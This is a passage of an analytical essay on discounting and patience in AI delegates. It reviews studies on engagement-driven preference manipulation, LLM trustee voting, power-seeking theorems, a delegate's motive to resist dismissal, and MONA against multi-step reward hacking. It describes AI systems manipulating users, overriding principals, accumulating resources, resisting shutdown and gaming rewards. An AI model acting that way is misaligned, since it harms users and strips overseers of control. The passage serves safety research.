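Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, points to another cost. She shows that, under standard assumptions, choosing how much to discount future generations is equivalent to choosing how much weight to give different age groups, so a planner who gives extra weight to people born later will also favour the young over the old in any given year. As a rough illustration, if the planner discounts future generations by one percentage point a year less than people discount their own later lives, someone 50 years older than another person gets about 60% of the weight they would otherwise have.

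There is also a democratic objection that a government should base its policies on its citizens' preferences, and so should discount the future as they do in private life. Robinson (1990) describes this view in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz, whom Caplin and Leahy quote, found it hard to see why we should respect people's choices about what to buy but not about when. Caplin and Leahy answer that policies will also affect these same people when they are older, and their older selves have no vote today. This seems to justify giving the older selves' preferences some weight, but it doesn't establish how much, and that weight largely determines which projects go ahead.

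### Training on approval in the moment

Developers of AI assistants have their own version of this problem, because much of the assistants' training relies on what people like at the time. Raters compare responses or users score them, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the result "alignment myopia", which rests on the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time.

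Flattery is the simplest case in which that assumption fails. A user who has quarrelled with a friend may like an answer that takes their side, and Denton and colleagues cite research in which such answers made people less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Training on written principles relies less on user ratings, but it usually still scores one response at a time.

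The paper reviews other people's research and doesn't test a new training method. It says that training is only one cause of the harms it describes, and that some long-term effects are good, such as less loneliness among people who already have friends. It recommends that developers use evidence from months or years of use, but acknowledges that this evidence is expensive to collect, hard to trace to a particular model behaviour, and usually arrives after training ends.

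Developers who can't measure long-term benefit may optimize for something easier to measure. Denton and colleagues describe how this happened with recommender systems, which choose what people see next on a platform. Early systems optimized for clicks, views and likes. When researchers and platforms saw that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, they switched to "long-term value". But they mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back, so compulsive use scored very well.

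Lengthening the horizon on a bad measure can be worse than leaving it short, because it can reward the system for changing its users. Suppose an assistant earns one point each day its user returns, which is half of all days. The assistant could spend ten days steering the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The user finds this annoying and returns on only 40% of those days, but on 80% of days afterwards. Over the first ten days, steering earns 4 points instead of 5, so a short-sighted assistant wouldn't do it. Over a full year, including those ten days, it earns 288 instead of about 183. The assistant doesn't need to plan this, since training that credits each response with a year of visits will reinforce whatever happened to change users' tastes this way.

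According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), researchers formalized this incentive for recommender systems in 2022 and extended the analysis to AI trained by reinforcement learning in 2024. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) adds that a developer whose revenue depends on attention has a further reason to train systems that act on it. The effect is hard to spot in a single conversation, where each response can look helpful. The paper recommends that developers separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that make training decisions.

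People change for good reasons, so a system fitted to their past preferences will serve them less and less well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may change people's preferences, rather than freezing them. Designers estimate how a person's preferences would develop under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and compare this with how they develop under the system. They then cap the difference the system may cause in any one step and in total over the whole period.

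The difficult part is choosing the baseline and measuring the difference. Gabaix and Laibson's two kinds of refusal look the same to an observer, so a measure based on choices alone could mistake a good forecast for manipulation. Such a measure might stop a delegate from telling the council that its dam is about to fail.

### A patient vote for a hundred invented people

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model votes on people's behalf according to their long-term interests. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, with a realistic spread of age, income, politics and religion. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then each voted on behalf of every person. Much stronger models have since overtaken all four.

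Ten of the policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on another five, such as vaccination and restricting carbon emissions. The researchers also asked the models about a reversed version of each policy, so that a "yes" to one version meant a "no" to the other. Before any of this, they asked each model for its own opinion on every policy, which they call its default.

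In the mirroring condition, which the paper calls "delegate", the researchers asked the model to predict how the person would vote, using five different wordings of the request.

In the trustee condition, the model instead estimated how good each outcome would be for the person. The name comes from political theory, where a trustee is a representative who follows their own judgement about what is best.

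Some trustee prompts asked for a score from 0 to 100 for each of six consecutive five-year periods, first if the policy passed and then if it failed. The researchers multiplied each period's score by a discount factor once for every period of delay, added the results and voted for the higher total. A factor of 1 counts all 30 years equally. The council's annual factor of 0.93 would be about 0.70 per five-year period. Other prompts asked only for one short-term and one long-term score, which the researchers combined with adjustable weights.

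Weighting the long term heavily moved the votes on the contested policies towards the models' own opinions. The figures for groups of voters are averages over the four models.

| Votes matching the model's default, contested policies | Mirroring | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
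| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The defaults leaned liberal, so Republican profiles had the furthest to move.

On the policies with an expert consensus, the trustee votes were closer to the experts' views in most models. Agreement rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku, and from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose answers depended heavily on the wording. As a trustee, it judged that every voter would be better off if the law allowed genetically modified food, but also that about 97% would be better off if the law banned it.

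Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. But the models' defaults almost always matched the experts on the consensus policies, so a pull towards the default would alone produce both results. To tell these explanations apart, we would need policies on which a model's default is wrong and the experts are right.

It is also unclear how much of the change comes from patience, because the two conditions differ in more than their time weights. The trustee prompts ask what would benefit a person, while mirroring asks how that person would vote. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her family, would vote against a universal pension. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it. The pension wins whatever the weights, so patience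 does not explain this change. In another example, Claude Sonnet scored universal healthcare for Maria, a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents, at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, against 75 and 50 without it. Her vote changes only when the long term gets more than half the weight.

Because the voters are imaginary, nobody can check whether the predicted votes are accurate or whether the trustee votes would serve the voters' interests, and nobody can ask Margaret whether she wanted a representative who would overrule her.

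### Whose patience?

Margaret's predicted reason for voting no was a belief in self-reliance, which has little to do with time. The trustee scores almost entirely omitted that belief because they measured benefits to her, and she was voting on a principle. A delegate that sets out to correct short-termism can easily end up correcting people's values, and it may sincerely describe both as taking the long view.

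Impatience can also be a sensible response to circumstances. Caplin and Leahy discuss people who would like to borrow but can't, and who therefore value money now more than savers do. Such people need credit, and making them wait for a larger benefit could hurt them even if the forecast is perfect and they have no present bias. If a government can borrow the money for a project from savers and repay them out of the benefits, a project that earns more than the market rate can leave everyone better off. A delegate that only applied a higher discount factor would put the burden of waiting on its poorest principals.

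When the principal is a group, it may be unclear how patient the group is, and so whether a delegate is overriding it. *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, by Gollier and Zeckhauser, shows that a group whose members differ in patience shouldn't use a constant discount factor for its joint investments, even if each member uses one individually. Suppose one councillor has an annual discount factor of 0.90 and another has 0.96. The average of the weights they give to a benefit one year away is 0.93. For a benefit 50 years away, the average weight is equivalent to a factor of about 0.95 a year, because the impatient councillor's weight is by then almost zero. A delegate that used 0.95 for a 50-year decision might therefore seem to be overriding the council when it was only averaging the members' weights.

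Denton and colleagues say developers who train AI for the long term should state whose welfare the training serves, over what horizon and according to which values. They don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare. Fulay and colleagues similarly think users should know when a system is acting as a trustee. They warn that if many systems acted as trustees, a few model providers could gain a great deal of influence over decisions, particularly if the systems were patient to whatever degree they happened to learn in training.

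The paternalism is much milder if the principal chooses the discount factor. A council could knowingly appoint a delegate that uses 0.95, publish the number and keep the right to change it. A present-biased council would also use that right to escape its own plans, so it might agree that any change takes effect only after a year. The delay removes the temptation because present bias favours only immediate relief.

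### When a delegate's advantages outweigh its different values

A principal who rejects the delegate's discount factor might still do well to appoint it. We often hire people whose priorities differ from ours, such as financial advisers whose fees we would rather not pay, because they know more or can do more than we can. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares a delegate's values with its accuracy and its "reach", meaning the acts open to it and so the decisions it will face.

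They first ask when a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision. If the two share the same values, the principal must totally trust the delegate's estimates. This means that when the principal learns that the delegate expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, the principal must come to expect it to be worth at least that much too. If their values may differ, the principal must also come to agree with the delegate's preferences between any two acts after learning what the delegate believes and wants. A fixed difference in patience rules this out. If the council has a discount factor of 0.93 and the delegate has one of 0.95, there is always some project that the delegate would approve and the council would refuse.

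Handing over a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides. If he shared her values, his decisions would get her about 2.33 on average. But he values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and Alice doesn't know which. Across the twelve equally likely cases, his decisions get her an average of about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. Bob's information would raise her average by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42.

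The same calculation works for patience. Suppose the council must decide on 20-year projects that cost 10 and will pay 0, 30 or 60, and it can't tell which is which. The council discounts at 0.93 a year, so the average payoff is worth about 7.0 today and it refuses them all. A delegate that discounts at 0.95 and can identify each project will approve those that pay 30 or 60. By the council's standards, a project that pays 30 loses about 3 and one that pays 60 gains about 4, so the council should appoint the delegate even though it gets one project in three wrong. If the best projects paid 50 instead of 60, the gain would fall to 1.7 and the council should keep the decision.

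A delegate can be worth appointing because it has options the principal lacks, even when the two agree about everything. In another example, Alice can choose whether to open any of three boxes and averages about 0.67 per box. Bob follows the same rule but also has access to two better boxes, and averages 1.9. Alice would gain from appointing him even if he charged her 1 each time. Similarly, the council's delegate for the dam might find cheaper finance or a contractor the council had never heard of.

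But reach may also include actions the council would never want anyone to take. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as an option that might be open to an AI system but not to a person. For a patient delegate, this could include persuading the councillors to stop objecting to its projects. Under the framework, the council can count such actions as a drawback only if it knows they are possible.

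Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that a principal could learn whether delegating helps by trying it repeatedly and comparing the results. They think this suits low-stakes, repeated decisions better than rare and important ones. It also works poorly for long-range decisions, because the council would have to wait 20 years to see how its first project turned out.

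## Whether valuing the future creates a motive to gather resources

An agent that cares how a project turns out in 20 years has a reason to acquire anything that will still help the project then, including money, staff and security in its own job. Advocates of short-sighted AI see this motive as the main danger of patience. Its strength depends on what the agent wants, what it must give up to get a resource, and how soon the resource becomes useful.

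Suppose a resource costs 10 now and yields 1 in every later period. An agent with a discount factor of γ values all those yields together at

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.90 this comes to 9, so the agent does not buy the resource. At γ = 0.95 it comes to 19, so the agent buys it. The break-even point is γ = 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent with a hard cut-off buys the resource if more than 10 periods remain after the purchase.

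No single level of patience makes an agent start to want resources, because the threshold depends on how much reward the agent must give up to get them. Giving up 100 periods' worth of a resource's yield is worthwhile only for agents with γ above about 0.99, while giving up half a period's yield is worthwhile for any agent with γ above a third. A more patient agent finds more resources worth acquiring, and only an agent with γ = 0 will never give up any reward for one.

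A period in this calculation is one step of the agent's work, and a fast system fits many steps into a day. A coding agent that takes a step every 10 seconds and cares only about its current eight-hour task has 2,880 steps ahead of it when it starts. If it can double its speed by spending 10 steps on getting more computing power, it makes up the lost time in under two minutes. Speed doesn't help when a resource's benefits depend on slower events outside the system. A new spillway won't protect the dam any sooner if the delegate thinks faster. A horizon of a few hours may therefore remove the motive to gather land or money but leave the motive to gather computing power and passwords.

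The calculation also assumes that the agent can use the yield. An agent that wants only to finish one maintenance report has no use for a permanent income, however patient it is. To show that patience is dangerous in general, we would need to know that resources help achieve most goals, or most of the goals AI systems are likely to have.

### A diagram with eight states

Turner and colleagues tried to prove something close to this. They illustrate their theorems with a small diagram in which an agent has three possible moves from a start state. It can shut down permanently. It can go left, through a doorway, into a room with places A and B, where it can stay at A indefinitely but must return to A after each visit to B. Or it can go right, through another doorway, into a room with places C and D, and stay in either. It can never return to the start.

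A reward function assigns each of the eight states a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there. Being off also has a reward, because some reward functions might favor it.

The power of a state is roughly the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well a perfect agent could do from there. The formula is

power = (1−γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − reward for the current state)

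The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets only the off state's reward, which averages 0.5, so its power is 0.5. An agent at C can choose the better of C and D, so its power is 0.67. An agent at A can also choose between two states, but if B is the better one, the agent can be there only every other step. When γ is close to 0, only the next step counts and A has the same power as C. As γ approaches 1, A's power falls to about 0.58.

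These figures depend on the range of goals considered. For an agent rewarded only for being off, being off is the most powerful position. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most" reward functions that didn't assume which ones are likely. They take any reward function and list all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. They say that most reward functions favour an action if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

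A reward function that gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else can be arranged in eight ways, one for each state. The agent shuts down in only one of these, where the reward is for being off. In six, the reward is in one of the rooms or doorways, and the agent goes there instead. In the last, the reward is at the start, and it makes no difference what the agent does.

Swapping the rewards in the left-hand room with those in the right-hand room, A with C and B with D, turns every case where going left is best into one where going right is best. The reverse doesn't always hold, because the agent can stay at D but not at B. Going right is therefore best for at least as many reward assignments as going left.

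The diagram also shows the effect of patience. If the rewards are independent random numbers, each first move has the following chance of being the best.

| First move | γ near 0 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 33% | 24% |
| Go left | 33% | 29% |
| Go right | 33% | 47% |

A very short-sighted agent looks only at the next state, so it compares being off with standing in either doorway, and each of the three is equally likely to be the best. A very patient agent compares only the places where it could end up, so it chooses to shut down less often as the number of those places grows. If the room on the right had 1,000 places to stay, the patient agent would shut down about 0.1% of the time, while the short-sighted one would still do so a third of the time.

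Turner and colleagues make the same point with the video game Pac-Man. A player next to a ghost can die at once or move away and keep thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions favour moving away, even though very few of them resemble the game's score.

That result, the most widely applicable of the theorems, applies at γ = 1, where the agent is perfectly patient and cares only about its average reward in the long run. It requires comparing only the places where the agent could end up. For lower values of γ, the theorems require one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, as the right-hand room does, and few realistic environments meet that condition. The paper proves that the power of a state changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, but leaves a similar proof about which actions are best to later work.

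### Goals that fit the training

Nobody gives an AI system a reward function at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit an agent's training, meaning goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. Usually several goals fit. For example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end both fit its training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

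Suppose such an agent meets a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and its goal makes shutting down the better choice. In this model, unlike the earlier one, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. Shutting down can therefore be better only if its reward is higher than theirs. If we swap the shutdown reward with that of one of those states, carrying on becomes better. The new goal still fits the training, because the agent never visited either state in training. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n+1) of the goals favour carrying on, which is 90% for nine states.

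A state counts only if the agent values all its future visits there, taken together, more than a single immediate visit. If the agent needs 10 steps to reach a state where it can then stay, the discount factor γ has to be above about 0.82, and if it needs 100 steps, above about 0.97. More distant states therefore count for a more patient agent, so the share of goals that favour carrying on rises with γ.

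The proof assumes that goals are picked at random from those compatible with the agent's training, and that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Together, these assumptions mean training has no influence on how the agent values the new states. An agent that had accepted shutdown in a million training episodes would be no more likely to accept it in the new situation. That seems implausible for a system that generalizes well. The CoinRun agent generalized in the wrong way, but its tendency to go to the end of the level still clearly came from its training.

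Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative and that γ is high, and they ask for work to relax them. The original theorems also covered only perfect agents. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends them to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. Being imperfect therefore does little to exempt an agent from the theorems. The dissertation also proves that when more power is at stake, a larger share of the settings leads to seeking it. But the share of possible settings that lead to power-seeking is not the probability that developers will end up with one of them.

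### When power predicts what an agent will do

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how much we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals except that it had some. In the paper's model, agents rank final outcomes and work towards them through a series of choices and chance events. An agent has more power in one position than another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

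If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the agent could do better there whatever it wanted, it is virtually certain to choose that position and will accept some risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power come close to giving this advantage, although Tarsney cautions that treating them as useful for every possible goal takes a good deal of idealization. Survival fits the argument better, because a surviving agent can always do nothing, which is roughly the only option a destroyed agent has.

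Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and in those cases counting options may not help predict what an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first position, where a good result is certain instead of about 92% likely. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 25% instead of about 11%. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

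His results are more informative about an agent that could achieve almost total control. For every such agent, being able to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good as any other position, and coming close is nearly as good. The results are much less informative about a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want.

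Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes however long they take, so they are in effect perfectly patient. An agent that cared only about the next hour would gain nothing from control it could win only next year. Almost total control would presumably take a long time to win, so patience probably matters most in the case where power is the best guide to behaviour.

### The steps that nobody has proved

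Several steps separate these theorems from a real system that takes resources from people, including the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favour keeping options open, which can be harmless, as when an agent avoids breaking a vase. They only conjecture that very patient agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

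An agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that the group would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when seeking power would disempower others. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, but he doesn't prove it.

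In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help agents achieve many goals but denies that they will do anything to get it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument that AI will cause catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about such things that they would disempower humanity to gain power.

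Patience complicates this reply. Suppose an agent dislikes robbery enough to count it as a one-off loss of 1,000. Robbing someone for a resource then means a total loss of 1,010 instead of 10, which raises the threshold from about 0.91 to 0.999. A patient enough agent would still commit the robbery. But if it also cares about the victims' later lives, and the robbery makes those worse by 2 in every later period, a yield of 1 per period is not worth having, however patient the agent is. Patience increases the weight of lasting harm as well as lasting gain, so a patient agent is most dangerous when it counts the gain in every later period but the harm only once.

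Thorstad's other objections concern how the theorems count goals. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either agents would behave this way, which would give us an easy way to retire them, or a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much like being off. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, in Dreamland or anywhere else.

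This seems right, but it limits the theorems more than the underlying worry. An agent that wants a sound dam has no interest in Dreamland, which has no dams, but it would still buy a resource that kept the dam sound if γ were high enough. The opening calculation depends on the agent having a continuing goal that resources help with, not on counting reward functions. Many of the jobs people want to give AI systems involve such a goal.

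Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had the rearranged goals. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the two values gives a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean it is just luck that he isn't that person. There are also many more ways to harm her than to help her. Including them increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. His point applies almost as strongly to Krakovna and Kramar's random choice among the goals that fit the training.

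Thorstad cites a test of GPT-4o as evidence that AI systems learn better values than this. Asked whether it would give every living human tumours for research in order to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence because, as Turner points out in his dissertation, a model can learn what people want without acting on it. The behaviour of agents in real incidents is a better guide than a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question.

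Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent will bring about a catastrophe with almost any fixed objective that concerns outcomes. The most important condition is that pursuing an arbitrary objective with great skill is much worse than doing nothing useful. Their argument doesn't depend on the agent being patient. In their model, designers can communicate only a limited amount of information about what they want, and the agent then finds the best plan for the resulting approximate objective.

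An incompetent agent is safe in this model: a coding agent that acted at random would be unlikely to damage an electricity grid, because it would struggle even to get its code accepted. The paper therefore proposes limiting capability, and it proves that the right limit gives good results as well as avoiding catastrophe. Because the model has no discount factor and an outcome can be a short stretch of events, it offers no assurance that a short horizon would be enough to avoid catastrophe. But like the power-seeking theorems, it assumes that the agent pursues its stated objective as far as it can, and Thorstad thinks a system that understood human instructions well wouldn't do that.

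### How patient owners end up with everything

The economics of saving does not depend on assumptions about random goals. Suppose someone lives off their savings and has logarithmic utility, meaning each doubling of their spending adds the same amount to their satisfaction. If their discount factor is δ, their best plan is to spend a fraction 1−δ of their wealth each period and save the rest. If savings are multiplied by a return R, wealth is multiplied by δR each period.

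At R = 1.05, someone with δ = 0.90 multiplies their wealth by 0.945 each period and has about 6% of it left after 50 periods. Someone with δ = 0.99 multiplies theirs by 1.0395 and has about seven times their starting wealth after the same time. If both started with the same wealth, the patient one owns 99% of their combined wealth after 50 periods. The patient owner spends less than the impatient one for the first 25 periods and more in every period after that.

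The patient owner wanted the same things as the impatient one, only later. Neither owner took anything from the other or had any interest in power, so honest saving is enough to concentrate wealth. Theorems about what most goals favour and evidence that an AI system has good moral values have no bearing on this case.

In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that in a society where people differ in patience, the most patient would eventually own all the capital and everyone else would live at subsistence level. In 1980 Robert Becker proved that a model of such an economy, in which households can't borrow against future wages, has a steady state where only the most patient household owns capital and the others live on their wages.

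As the most patient household accumulates capital, the return on savings, R, falls. It stops falling when δR = 1 for that household, because the household then no longer wants to accumulate more. If its δ is 0.98, that happens at a return of about 1.02. A household with δ = 0.96 then has a δR of about 0.98, so it gradually uses up whatever it owns. The outcome depends on relative patience, so the household with δ = 0.98 would lose its capital in the same way if one with δ = 0.99 joined the economy.

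Proving that an economy will reach a steady state is harder than showing that it can stay in one. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* reviews the conditions under which economists have proved convergence. In models that move one period at a time, they have needed extra assumptions, for example that employers pay wages in advance or that households can borrow. In 2013, Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger proved that in Ramsey's original version, where time is continuous, the economy always converges and the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

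Real economies are less extreme, and economists have found several reasons why. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) points out that patient people die, and the heirs who inherit their money may be less patient. Mortality also makes people save less, because they discount the future for the chance that they won't live to see it. At a return of 1.05, an immortal person accumulates wealth if δ is above about 0.95, but someone with a 2% chance of dying each period needs a δ above about 0.97. Neither limit would apply to an AI system that people could copy or restore and whose successors kept its goals.

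Population growth can also prevent wealth from becoming completely concentrated. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model an economy in which new people keep arriving with no wealth. Either the most patient people end up owning everything, or less patient people own some capital too. The second outcome is probably possible because newcomers reduce the amount of capital per person, which keeps the return high enough for moderately patient people to accumulate capital as well. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can shift the economy from the first outcome to the second.

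Some evidence suggests a weaker tendency between countries. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances and the external wealth* uses large international surveys and finds that countries with more patient people tend to run persistent trade and income surpluses and so accumulate foreign assets. Countries also differ in many other ways, and none has come close to owning all the world's assets.

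Patience concentrates wealth only when some people have more of it than others. When Andolfatto and Redekop made everyone in their simulated economies more patient, wages, wealth and wellbeing generally rose and the return on capital fell. Patient AI delegates might have a similar effect if they were available to everyone. If only a few people had them, the outcome would probably be closer to the one Ramsey described.

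### Owners and stewards

Ramsey's result applies to principals but not directly to their delegates, because a delegate that saves for its principal owns nothing. If the dam council gives a delegate a fund to manage and the fund grows sevenfold, the gain belongs to the council. Principals with patient delegates will gradually come to own more than those without, which gives everyone else a reason to appoint delegates at least as patient.

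But someone who controls another's savings also has power, and this power grows with the savings. Suppose the council collects 20 a year in taxes and puts 100 into a fund that earns 5%. At first, the fund earns 5 a year, a quarter of the tax revenue. If the delegate saves as an owner with δ = 0.99 would, the fund earns about 35 a year after 50 years. Most of the council's income then comes from a fund that the delegate runs but has never owned.

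Whether this gives the delegate power over the council depends on who defers to whom. If the delegate would return the fund on request, the council has gained all the power that the money brings. If councillors have grown used to approving whatever the delegate proposes, the delegate decides in practice, much as any of Tarsney's friends could choose the pizza. If the delegate can prevent its own dismissal, the council has very little control over the fund, even though it owns it.

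A delegate can have a strong motive to prevent its dismissal even if it cares only about the council's welfare. Suppose it values the council's spending with logarithmic utility and δ = 0.99, and expects the council, if left to itself, to spend at the rate that is optimal for δ = 0.90. The delegate would consider that so wasteful that it would rather keep control of a thousandth of the fund than hand all of it back. If the delegate's δ were 0.95 and the council's 0.93, it would give up at most about 7% of the fund to stay in control. The motive comes from the difference in patience and shrinks quickly as that difference narrows. It would disappear if the two were equally patient and equally competent.

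The prospect of dismissal affects owners and stewards differently. Suppose the council has a 10% chance of dismissing its delegate each year. A delegate with δ = 0.99 that cares only about what it achieves in office has to multiply its discount factor by 0.9. The result, 0.89, is below the threshold of 0.91, so the delegate no longer buys the resource that costs 10 and yields 1 a year. Mortality limits an owner's saving in the same way. A steward that cares about the dam whoever is in charge doesn't shorten its horizon, because the dam will still be there after its dismissal. Its concern for the council's future makes it useful but also reluctant to leave.

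The delegate's reluctance to step down isn't inevitable, because it depends on the delegate caring only about how much the council can spend and when. A delegate that also wanted the council to make its own decisions would count staying on against the council's wishes as a loss, and patience would make that loss larger because it would last. Designers could also try penalizing power or limiting ambition. They would have to instill any of these through training, which is the only way they can influence the system's goals.

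## Short-sighted training guided by a far-sighted overseer

A delegate that cares about the council's fund for decades has a reason to keep control of it for decades. The council might avoid this by having a person look ahead instead. As in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example, the delegate would propose one step at a time and earn reward only for how useful that person expected the step to be, in this case over the next 20 years.

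Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a training method of this kind in 2025, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In a blog post about it, they distinguish two ways reinforcement learning can make a system take account of the future. With "foresight-via-optimization", training credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so training can discover any sequence of actions that pays off, including ones no human would think of. With "foresight-via-reward", the person setting the reward raises it for actions they expect to be useful later. MONA excludes foresight-via-optimization, so training can supply foresight only through the reward.

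### Arthur and Hugh

The idea goes back to 2014, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described it in *Approval directed agents*. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action himself, so he could oversee many agents like Arthur.

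Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage in this arrangement than in a system with a goal of its own. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does a mediocre job and somebody notices. A system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error.

The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hopes to raise this limit by giving Hugh more time, more assistants and eventually help from Arthur. He would also let Hugh use hindsight, which MONA rules out.

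### From a sum of rewards to a single step

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its discounted sum of rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Myopic optimization drops everything after r₁, which is the same as setting γ to 0. An agent trained only on that would often be useless, so MONA adds an approval term, a₁. This is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent then maximizes

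r₁ + a₁

Suppose the dam delegate first chooses where to put ten strain gauges, and a year later earns one point for each gauge with a normal reading. If the gauges are on the weakest parts of the wall, its best repairs can get it six normal readings. If they are on the soundest parts, it gets ten. An engineer gives 3 points of approval for choosing the weak parts and 1 for the sound parts. In ordinary training with γ close to 1, the weak parts earn about 3 + 6 = 9 points and the sound parts about 1 + 10 = 11, so the delegate learns to choose the sound parts. Under MONA, only the engineer's approval counts towards the choice, so the delegate learns to choose the weak parts. MONA also trains it to earn as many normal readings as it can from the gauges already in place, but those points don't affect where it puts them.

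This is an example of what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough. The engineer only has to see no good reason to put gauges on sound concrete, even if she doesn't realize that the delegate is gaming the readings.

The paper's Theorem 3.1 states which parts of the future an agent has an incentive to control. Its proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximize. Under ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the task. For example, the placement of the gauges affects next year's readings, which affect a reward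 the agent is trying to maximize. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the current state.

Approval is on that list, so the delegate still has an incentive to make a bad placement sound clever. The theorem also covers only what the training objective rewards, and the trained system could have learned other aims.

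MONA produces optimal behaviour if the approval perfectly reflects what the best possible agent could go on to achieve. If the approval reflects what a human expert could go on to achieve, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. An agent that only imitated the expert could never do better. Both results assume that the approval is accurate and that training works perfectly.

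### Easy tests and a blocked camera

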